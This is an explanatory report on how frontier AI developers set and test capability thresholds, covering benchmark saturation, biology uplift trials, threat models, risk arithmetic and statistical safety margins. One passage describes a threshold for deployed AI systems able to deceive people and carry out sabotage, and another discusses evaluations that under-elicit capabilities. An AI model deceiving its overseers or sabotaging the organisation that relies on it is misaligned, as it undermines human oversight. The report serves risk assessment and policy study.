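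OpenAI says on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model has reached the ceiling of three benchmarks, including the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to company figures reported by the programmer Simon Willison. A more capable successor could not score higher. On ExploitGym, another cybersecurity test, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%, so that test can still distinguish between them and has room to measure the next model.

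Once a test is saturated, meaning that new models all score near the maximum, a company with a limit of 40% would hold back every new model, including those that pose little danger. It also couldn't measure how far a model is from the next tier, which an argument from safeguards requires. Replacing the test solves this for a while, but the company then has to choose a new limit and can't extend the trend from the old scores.

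People don't always agree on when a test is saturated. Anthropic described one virology test as saturated because Claude had scored above the average for human experts. Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake, since the best model had answered only 43.8% correctly. Experts are a natural point of comparison, but a model may become dangerous at a score higher or lower than theirs.

### From a score to real help

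That test, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, and its questions were meant to be impossible to answer with an internet search. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, about half the score of OpenAI's o3. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern with its own questions. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models exceeded its expert baseline in biology and chemistry by up to 60%, and were up to 90% better than experts at helping to solve problems with laboratory experiments. A company that based its release decision on these scores might conclude that its model could replace an expert adviser.

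But a person has to use the model's advice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. These novices scored 27.7% on the virology test, while novices who had only the internet scored 5.1%. The novices with models beat the experts, who scored 22.2% in this study, but on several tests they did worse than the best model did alone. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research, they scored 42.2% and the best model scored 60.5%.

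Novices' accuracy rose overall from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. Zhang and colleagues describe this as making novices 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the number, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Only ten people took the written tests, and some participants had experience writing prompts. The participants did all the work on computers.

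Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the same generation of models in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. After four hours of training in how to use AI models, 77 were randomly assigned to use the models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The researchers had picked these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks, including the virology test.

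The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, they stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told the participants which methods or materials to use, and the scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates.

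| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Four people with models and five without completed all three core tasks, so the trial found no benefit on its main measure. None of the differences on single tasks was statistically significant either, although the difference on cell culture was close. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

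The main result is weak evidence that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish the core tasks. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The confidence interval for the main measure includes the roughly twofold advantage they had planned for.

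The yes-or-no measure also hid some progress. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group completed the step. A capability threshold loses the same kind of information, since a developer that checked only whether novices finished would have missed this modest advantage.

Even so, the benefit in the laboratory was much smaller than expected from the test scores. Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason is that experts usually write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues also suggest that the participants may have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, though people who used the models more did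 no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

The trial could overstate or understate the danger. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so a real attack would be harder. But attackers could also work for longer than eight weeks and use newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

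Other evidence suggests that models help more in the laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that in AISI's internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Measuring uplift from such results requires a comparison group, since some of Hong and colleagues' participants succeeded without a model. Automation may also reduce the need for manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biological work that also requires software skills, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA.

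Laboratory trials are therefore better evidence than question sets, but they are too slow to run for every release. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, by which time companies had released newer models. Cheaper trials leave out much of what makes laboratory trials valuable. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared how well the company's own model and Kimi K3 helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus, but nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help. The sample was small and had one large outlier, so the trial is weak evidence for that conclusion.

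Researchers disagree about how much weight question sets should have. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that governments should not rely on or mandate tests that lack theoretical validity or rigorous methods. SecureBio, a non-profit that helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, accepts in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that uplift studies on biological tasks would be the strongest evidence, but argues that evaluations are still important as weaker evidence.

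Ho and Berg's position explains when each side is right. A low score can support release, but a high score is ambiguous, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. Question sets worked well for screening while models were failing them, but now that the leading models pass, developers have to find out what the high scores mean.

### Thresholds defined as scores

A capability threshold gives the developer something to compare a test score with. A score of 43.8% on a virology test becomes evidence for or against release only once the developer has said what kind of help would matter, to whom, and how someone able to give that help would perform on the test.

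This advantage disappears if the developer defines the threshold as a score, as Anthropic did in 2023 for early signs of autonomous replication. If some of the test's tasks were broken, or a better harness raised the score, the threshold would move even though the danger had not changed.

If a company had set a limit of 80% on SWE-bench Verified, it would have needed a new limit when OpenAI rejected that benchmark in February 2026, and another if it had then adopted SWE-Bench Pro. A threshold such as the ability to replace an entry-level researcher would have stayed the same through both changes. But the company would have had less reliable evidence than it had thought for deciding whether its model had reached that threshold.

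## How are capability thresholds chosen?

To set a capability threshold, a developer starts with a harm severe enough to justify holding back a model. It writes down how someone could use a model to cause that harm and looks for the step that most would-be attackers can't manage today. The threshold is the ability that would get them past that step. After setting the threshold, the developer chooses tests to show whether a model has that ability.

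### From a harm to an ability

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features that the industry body's members use to choose which harms to cover. The model must add to the risk beyond what existing tools such as search engines already allow. The harm must also be large, have a credible way of occurring, and happen too quickly or be too permanent for the company to correct afterwards.

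Developers don't agree on how large a harm their thresholds should guard against. xAI's framework considers harms of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. For comparison, the UK government's National Risk Register classifies an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, and Anthropic's higher biological threshold concerns events at least comparable to COVID-19. A poisoning that kills a hundred people probably takes less skill than starting a pandemic, so a developer worried about the smaller event should set a lower capability threshold.

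The developer then writes the threat model. Analysts can start from a disaster and ask how a model might help cause it, or start from what models can do and ask what disasters could follow. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both, drawing on specialists, tabletop exercises and the history of similar technologies. The resulting threat model is a chain of tasks. In one of Meta's threat scenarios, a model breaks into a large company's fully patched network, finds sensitive data, moves between machines and steals the data without human help. xAI lists five steps in the design of a biological or chemical weapon.

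The next task is to find the step most likely to stop an attacker. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an amateur has a 50% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 1.6% chance of completing the last. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.1%. A model that made one of the easier steps certain would double that chance to 0.2%. A model that made the hardest step certain would raise it to 6.25%, a more than sixtyfold increase. The hardest step is therefore the natural place for a threshold.

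Anthropic bases its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on what it sees as the main obstacle to making them, a shortage of expertise. In its view, perhaps only hundreds of people in the world can do the most difficult work. A model reaches the threshold if it can stand in for one of these specialists, so that a well-funded team could complete the whole project without recruiting one.

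If a developer picks the wrong obstacle, it will test for the wrong ability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a set of proposals from the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of novices who learn how to make a weapon. The risk might be tolerable if they had almost no chance of getting the materials, but nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, so the paper recommends setting the threshold as if the knowledge mattered. It also warns that an attacker could combine a general-purpose model with a specialised scientific one, and that tests of the general model alone would miss what the two can do together.

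Anthropic once set a threshold without completing the threat model. Its 2023 policy required stronger protections for models that could replicate autonomously. In October 2024 Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that the ability, at the level it first considered, didn't call for those protections. Under the revised policy, a model that reached that level would prompt more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would no longer trigger those safeguards automatically. Mistakes like this are easier to make about autonomous models than about weapons or cyberattacks, because analysts have no past cases to study.

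### Choosing tests and margins

Meta pairs its network break-in scenario with the ability to reliably solve complex capture-the-flag exercises at a professional level, which testers can check. In 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance. It argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Its current policy still does not list in detail the evaluations that would show a model had crossed a threshold.

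This lets Anthropic use better tests as they appear, but outsiders can't know beforehand which results would count. Raman and colleagues want thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. In a comparison from November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, noted that Anthropic kept a more specific list of worrying weapons capabilities but shared it only with selected organisations. There is a security reason to restrict the list, because an attacker could use it to learn what to ask for.

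xAI's framework had the opposite problem. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI required its models to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Anyone with the questions could check those limits. But xAI didn't connect either number to a threat scenario or to particular safeguards, even though the same framework contained a death toll and a five-step account of weapon design. The first number also measures whether a model refuses to answer, so a model could meet the limit while having all the dangerous knowledge.

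The developer must also decide how far below the dangerous level to place the threshold. Raman and colleagues suggest placing it where a model gives "substantial" help, which leaves some room before the help becomes severe. They use "substantial" to mean more than detectable. For example, a 10% improvement in the accuracy of an attacker's plans might be detectable but not significant. If any detectable improvement counted, a developer would have a reason to avoid tests sensitive enough to detect small improvements.

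One proposal is to use larger safety margins where mistakes are harder to correct. For a model whose weights the company will publish, the proposed threshold is about halfway to the level of a human expert. The proposed threshold is also lower for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, because a software patch is usually quicker and cheaper than a physical defence against a pathogen.

### Working from a risk limit

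Words such as "substantial" don't specify how much help is too much. In principle, a developer could calculate that amount from a limit on risk.

Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. On average, that gives 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. If an increase of up to 0.01 attacks a year is acceptable, the total may rise to 0.02, which means each person's chance of success may double to 0.2%. The developer would then set its threshold at the ability to double an attacker's chance of success.

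If a hundred people a year attempt an attack and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is already 0.1 a year. The same limit allows 0.11, so each person's chance may rise only to 0.11%, an increase of 10%.

| Attempts a year | Successful attacks a year without the model | Highest acceptable chance per attempt | Multiple of the original 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
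| 1 | 0.001 | 1.1% | 11 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 2 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.101% | 1.01 |

Suppose *n* people attempt an attack each year, each with a chance *p* of success, and society tolerates *L* additional successful attacks a year. The model may then multiply each person's chance of success by at most 1 + *L*/(*np*).

Nobody knows *n* well, because people plan such attacks in secret and many probably give up before anyone notices. The original chance of success is just as uncertain. With ten attempts a year and an original chance of 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the model could make each attempt eleven times as likely to succeed and stay within the limit.

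A model might also encourage more people to attempt the attack. If ten more people try because they expect the model to help, there will be twenty attempts a year. At the original 0.1%, those attempts use up the whole allowance even if the model's advice is useless. A capability threshold doesn't capture this effect, because it concerns how much the model helps each person.

If there are a hundred attempts a year, a developer can't consider only the hardest step. In the five-step attack, raising the chance of completing one easy step from 50% to 55% raises the chance of completing the whole attack by 10%, the most the limit allows. Current trials couldn't reliably detect a change that small. For example, the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial were compatible with both a 10% rise and a doubling.

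Several companies may also share the same limit. If five of them each add 0.01 attacks a year, the total increase is 0.05. If a company has analysed only some of the ways its model could cause harm, the ways it hasn't analysed will also use up part of the limit. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend stricter thresholds when analysts have considered fewer scenarios.

The same calculation can show how much risk a given threshold allows. If each attempted attack has a 0.1% chance of success, a company that lets its model at most double that chance is accepting up to 0.01 additional successful attacks a year if there are ten attempts, and up to 0.1 if there are a hundred. Any capability threshold therefore implies some tolerance for risk, even if the company hasn't calculated it.

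The Frontier Model Forum defends capability thresholds as a compromise between risk limits and limits on the computing power used in training. Computing power is easy to measure, but better algorithms can make a small model dangerous, and many large models may be harmless. The Forum thinks computing power is useful at most as a first filter. Capability is more closely connected to harm, and developers can test for it without knowing how many attackers there are. But they still need some idea of that number to justify where they set the threshold.

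### Do developers state their tolerance?

The research group SaferAI checked whether companies explain where their thresholds come from. Its December 2025 study, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for not mentioning the subject to 100% for meeting the highest standard.

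None of the twelve companies stated a tolerance that combined the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI put a number on severe harm but didn't say what probability of it would be acceptable, so it scored 10% on that criterion. Meta also scored 10%, for hoping that publishing its approach would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. Meta scored highest overall on setting a tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%.

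Most companies did better at describing unacceptable outcomes in words. Meta scored 75% for listing the catastrophes it wanted to prevent in each area. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to a heightened risk of severe harm without defining "heightened" or "severe".

SaferAI also looked for evidence of how companies chose their tolerances and found almost none. Nearly all the companies scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, and none showed in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within a stated tolerance.

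These grades measure only what the companies published. A company could score well with a precise threshold that was far too high, or score badly because it kept a careful analysis private. The researchers acknowledge that their criteria are aspirational for such a young field and that reviewers might disagree about individual grades. They graded Anthropic's policy from May 2025, not its 2026 rewrite. The study is therefore poor evidence that any particular threshold is in the wrong place. It is much better evidence that outsiders can't check where the thresholds should be, because the companies haven't published the reasoning that connects them to an acceptable level of risk.

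The Berkeley recommendations, by Raman and colleagues, also leave out specific numbers. They set the threshold for weapons at a model that is "substantially more useful" than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. For automated AI research, they give a template in which a model speeds up development by *y*% and raises the likelihood of losing control by *z*%, and they leave governments and companies to choose the values.

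### Current wording

The table below compares the thresholds of four developers. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, and OpenAI's come from its April 2025 framework. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI was still using the Critical level in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Google DeepMind's critical capability levels are from version 3.0 of its framework (September 2025), and Meta's outcome-based thresholds are from version 1.1 (July 2025). The table follows Ho and Berg's reading of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies on whom their biological thresholds cover.

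| Threshold | Who gets help | Baseline | Severity | How far it can be measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: non-novel chemical or biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | None stated in the threshold | Potential for catastrophic damage | Uplift trials can approximate it, but "significantly help" has no number |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Testers judge whether the model can replace a world-leading specialist |
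| Anthropic: automated AI research | Large teams of top researchers | Expected progress, and the fastest sustained progress without much help from AI | Threats to international security or the global balance of power | Partly numerical: full replacement of research staff at competitive cost, or doubled progress |
| OpenAI: High | For biology, people with few resources and some scientific background; for AI research, OpenAI's researchers | Existing routes to harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Mostly descriptive |
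| OpenAI: Critical | For biology, well-resourced experts; for AI research, OpenAI itself | For AI research, the pace of progress in 2024 | As for High, but through new routes | Numerical for AI research: one generation of progress in a fifth of the time |
| Google DeepMind: critical capability levels | For biology, people with few resources and some scientific background; for AI research, research teams | For AI research, historical rates of progress | "Severe harm", undefined | Descriptive |
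| Meta: outcome-based thresholds | Whoever carries out a listed threat scenario | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models | A listed catastrophe, such as the automated break-in at a well-protected company | Tests based on scenarios, plus a judgement about whether the model "uniquely" enables them |

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds differ in how they can be tested as well as in the size of the harm. A trial with science graduates could provide evidence about the first. The second concerns a well-funded team that would otherwise need one of a few hundred specialists. A developer could hardly recruit enough such teams for a randomised trial, so it would have to rely more on expert judgement.

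According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI research if its impact would match giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer. OpenAI can picture this level of help, but it would have to estimate how much more its researchers would achieve with it.

Meta starts from outcomes instead of abilities. It lists catastrophes, writes scenarios that could lead to each, and asks how far a model would enable them. If the model gives no significant uplift, Meta may release it. If it gives significant uplift but can't enable a whole scenario, Meta doesn't release it. If it can uniquely enable a whole scenario, Meta stops development. The Frontier Model Forum sees an advantage in this approach because scenarios stay relevant longer than lists of abilities, and because the same ability can serve good and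 bad purposes. Meta still has to decide which abilities each scenario requires, so it also faces the difficulties of choosing tests.

Some thresholds also depend on how people use a model. Anthropic has one for AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act autonomously and deceive people. It applies if such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later catastrophe much more likely. The same model could meet this threshold in one deployment but not in another where it has less access.

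### Double the rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the most numerical of its three in the table. It is reached if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). It is also reached if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which Anthropic interprets as a doubling of the rate of progress, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

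To explain what doubling the rate of progress means, Anthropic imagines a year in which developers train with three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Together these give a 9-fold "effective scale-up", equivalent to using nine times the computing power with the old algorithms. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one. Each multiplies the scale-up by nine, so the total would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

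That standard is demanding if AI speeds up only algorithmic progress. If computing power still grows threefold in the year, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient to reach the 81-fold total. That would take three years at the old pace, so algorithmic progress must run three times as fast to double overall progress. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress.

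For a doubling to count, the new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly have caused much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it wouldn't consider the threshold crossed if automated research only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply. Anthropic might estimate that progress was far faster than it would have been without AI, but the trend might continue without accelerating. The threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, so a company could depend heavily on AI for its research and still be below the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that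 the threshold has been difficult to define.

OpenAI's Critical level requires faster progress, with a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, taking a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Five times the rate in Anthropic's example, kept up for a whole year, would be a 59,049-fold scale-up (9⁵). The comparison is rough because OpenAI counts generations of models and doesn't require a full year. OpenAI promised to halt further development at Critical, while Anthropic recommends that developers who reach its threshold make a strong safety case and protect their models against attackers backed by leading states.

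These thresholds can only partly guide a release decision. A developer can test whether a model does the work of a research engineer, but it can't measure a doubling of progress by testing one model. For that, it has to observe or forecast several months of research, then work out how much of the change was due to AI.

### Compared with what?

Uplift can only be measured against a baseline. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance of success with only the internet and 0.3% with a rival company's model, and a new model would also give 0.3%. The new model triples the attacker's chance compared with the internet alone but adds nothing compared with the rival model. A developer could therefore hold the model back or release it, depending on which baseline it chose.

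The first comparison shows how much AI has increased the danger relative to a world without such models. Most uplift studies do roughly this by comparing people who use a model with people who have only internet access. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold uses a similar baseline, a world with access only to the best models of 2023. Measuring from that baseline includes nearly all the help AI has added since then, whichever company's model provided it. But testers would have to give the comparison group models from 2023 or estimate how the group would have done with them.

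Other developers have compared their models with whatever is available at the time. The Frontier Model Forum reported in June 2025 that Microsoft considered the uplift a model gave beyond current tools, including models with published weights, and that Amazon looked for material uplift beyond public research and existing tools. Meta asked whether a model allowed something "net new", and counted other frontier models among existing resources.

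There is a good argument for updating the baseline. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding one more model prevents little harm and denies everyone else its benefits. A fixed baseline also puts a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals ignore it. And the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so a comparison with 2023 becomes less realistic each year.

With a moving baseline, risk can grow through a series of small steps, which the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a model may at most double an attacker's chance of success, and each new model raises that chance by 20% over the last. Every model is far below the limit when compared with its predecessor. But after four models the chance is about 2.07 times the original (1.2⁴), and after ten it is about six times. Measured against a fixed baseline, the fourth model would have exceeded the limit. A moving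 baseline also lets one careless company raise the level of risk that everyone else treats as normal.

Raman and colleagues accept that comparisons with other models can help measure the effect of a particular release, but they don't want developers to rely on them alone. They are especially concerned about published weights. A company can't withdraw these, so each such release permanently raises the baseline for the next. They think comparing one open release with the last would be a "slippery slope".

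A developer can use one baseline to assess how dangerous a model is and another to decide which safeguards it needs. The Frontier Model Forum found that in 2025 Anthropic compared a model's capabilities with a fixed 2023 baseline, but could reconsider the required safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI could also relax its requirements in response to a rival, provided it confirmed that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announced the change, and kept stronger safeguards than the rival had. Google wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

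This arrangement makes the danger visible even when the company decides it can't reduce that danger alone. SaferAI objected that such clauses tie safety standards to what the industry does instead of to absolute risk. Anthropic's current policy addresses part of the objection by requiring the company to acknowledge significant absolute risks, even when its own contribution is small. If the company justifies going ahead by comparing itself with rivals, it must also describe their capabilities and safeguards and explain how these affected its decision.

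### Who decides what is acceptable?

Threat modelling can show which ability would make an attack more likely, but not how many more attacks people should accept in return for a model's benefits. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, says the final judgement about risks and benefits requires public discussion and suitable forms of governance.

Raman and colleagues argue that governments should set the acceptable levels of harm and that developers should have to prove that their models stay within them. They cite a 2024 survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. One reason is that people bear the harm unequally. A wealthy country might be able to withstand damage to its infrastructure that would be catastrophic for a poorer one, and a company in the wealthy country has no obvious right to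 choose for both.

Developers know their models best, and they can change a threshold quickly when a threat model proves wrong, as Anthropic did with autonomous replication. A regulator that wrote a threshold for the wrong ability into law might take years to correct it. This is a reason for public bodies to set the acceptable risk and for developers to decide, subject to outside review, which abilities would exceed it.

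Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories set their own measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, but they must justify them and include safety margins.

Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. If the decision to go ahead relies heavily on a comparison with rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

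## How should a developer decide when a model may be near a threshold?

Once a developer has set a threshold, it has to decide which side of it each new model is on. This is easy when a model fails nearly every test. When a model is close to the threshold, the results usually leave some doubt, and the developer has to decide how much to accept. It could mistakenly restrict a harmless model or release a dangerous one without the protections it needs.

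### Four sources of uncertainty

Suppose a company's threat model implies that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete half of all tasks of a certain kind, such as breaking into typical office networks. The company gives its new model 50 of these tasks, and the model solves 20, or 40%. This score is ten percentage points below the danger level, but the company has four reasons to doubt that the model's actual ability is that far below it.

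One source of uncertainty is sampling error. The 50 tasks are a sample of all the tasks the company could have set, and the model might have solved 17 or 24 of a different 50.

The tasks may also measure the wrong ability. A practice network has no staff who might notice an intruder, so a model could succeed there and fail against a real company. Or the tasks may rule out a method that works well in reality, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password, which would make the model look weaker than it is.

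Testers may also fail to bring out everything the model can do, for example by allowing it only one attempt at each task. If a model succeeds at a task 20% of the time and an attacker can tell when an attempt has worked, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵). In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that this had led it to substantially underestimate its models.

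This risk is greater if other people will try harder than the testers did. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for conservative evaluations because outsiders may work much harder to draw out an ability than Google does to assess it. The framework makes an exception for AI research, where Google doesn't expect other groups to put in significantly more effort than it does. Google can also use its own progress in speeding up research as evidence of this ability.

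Finally, a model may improve after release, as users build better tools around it or train it further. Anthropic's 2025 policy accounted for the possibility that, within months of testing, someone might make a model more capable by modifying it through the company's fine-tuning service, or by stealing it and building on it.

Adding tasks to the test reduces only the sampling error. Suppose the company sets 500 tasks and the model solves 36% of them. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 40%, below the danger level of 50%. But if better tools would add 14 percentage points, the model is already at that level. Running another 5,000 tasks with the same poor tools would only narrow the interval around a score that is too low.

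### A test with 50 tasks

Sampling error is the easiest of the four to calculate. The Wilson interval, a common method, gives the range of true success rates compatible with a test result. At 95% confidence, the range contains every rate *p* that is within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of the observed success rate, where *n* is the number of tasks. For 20 successes out of 50, the range is about 28% to 54%. This includes the danger level of 50%, so the company hasn't ruled out that the model has reached the threshold.

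With *p* at 50% and *n* at 50, the formula gives a margin of 13.9 percentage points. The developer can therefore rule out the threshold only if the model scores below 36.1%, which means solving 18 tasks or fewer. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would solve 18 or fewer about 3% of the time, and 20 or fewer about 10% of the time.

With a larger test, the company can use a smaller margin. The last column of the table shows how often the company would clear a model with a true rate of 40%, which is below the danger level.

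| Tasks | Highest result that rules out a true rate of 50% | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18 (36%) | 34% |
| 100 | 40 (40%) | 54% |
| 200 | 86 (43%) | 83% |
| 500 | 228 (46%) | Over 99% |

With 50 tasks, the company would fail to clear about two-thirds of such models. The larger tests mainly benefit the company by letting it clear more harmless models. They hardly change the chance of clearing a model exactly at the danger level, which the choice of 95% confidence keeps at roughly 3% for any test size.

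These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If the 50 tasks come from ten software projects, and a model that can solve one task in a project can usually solve the others, the test may be little more informative than one with ten independent tasks. The figures also assume that the company runs the test once. If it ran five different 50-task tests on a model exactly at the danger level and counted only the lowest score, the company would have about a 15% chance of clearing the model.

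The choice of 95% is a convention. At 99% confidence, the model would have to solve 15 tasks or fewer.

### Safety buffers and guard bands

The gap between the 50% danger level and the 36% pass mark is a safety buffer. Inspectors who check products against a legal or technical limit also use a buffer, which they call a guard band. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide also known as JCGM 106, explains how to choose one.

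Suppose an inspector must check that waste water contains no more than a permitted concentration of mercury. The simplest rule is to accept any sample that measures below the limit. But if a sample measures almost exactly at the limit, the inspector has about a 50% chance of making the wrong decision. The guide calls this rule "shared risk", because the producer and the user both bear the consequences of mistakes.

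To protect the user, the inspector can accept only samples that measure below the limit by a set margin, called a guard band. A common default sets the guard band at twice the standard uncertainty of the measurement. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that an accepted sample is really over the limit is then at most 2.3%. The 50-task test's buffer of 13.9 percentage points is close to this default. For a model with a true rate of 50%, the standard uncertainty is 7.1 points, and twice that is 14.1.

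Police can use a guard band in the opposite direction. In an example from OIML, a radar measures speeds with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be at least 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only if the radar shows about 107 km/h or more. Some speeding drivers will not get a ticket, but the police will almost never ticket someone who was within the limit. Any guard band reduces one kind of mistake by making the other more common.

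An AI developer can't use this method unchanged, because the guide assumes that inspectors have already corrected for every significant systematic error they know of. Poor elicitation is a systematic error, since it lowers a model's score every time, and a developer can only guess at the correction. If the developer expects better elicitation to add up to 8 percentage points and improvements after release to add up to 6, the model's true rate under the test conditions must be below 36%, not 50%. In a test with 50 tasks, the model must solve 11 or fewer to show this. With 200 tasks, the highest passing score rises from 22% to 29%, but adding more tasks can't raise it above 36%.

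A safety margin cannot correct for a test that measures the wrong ability. A model that scores 5% on irrelevant questions may still be dangerous, so the developer needs a different test.

The guide adds that mistakes are rarer when a factory seldom makes products near the limit. AI developers lose that advantage as their models approach a threshold. Each flagship model is usually more capable than the last, so if the previous one was just below the threshold, the next is likely to be very close to or above it. The developer should account for this before seeing any results, and ask for stronger evidence than it would need for a model that closely resembles several harmless ones.

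### Comparing the costs

To decide how large the buffer should be, a developer has to compare the consequences of applying safeguards unnecessarily with those of omitting them when they are needed. Let *C* be the total downside of applying safeguards, including staff time and the harm done by blocking legitimate requests. Let *L* be the expected harm that the safeguards avert if the model is above the threshold, and let *p* be the probability that it is. The safeguards avert *p* × *L* on average, so they are worth applying when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

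Suppose the safeguards cost $10 million and would avert $200 million of expected harm if the model is above the threshold. The developer should apply them if the probability that the model is above the threshold exceeds 5%, which is $10 million divided by $200 million.

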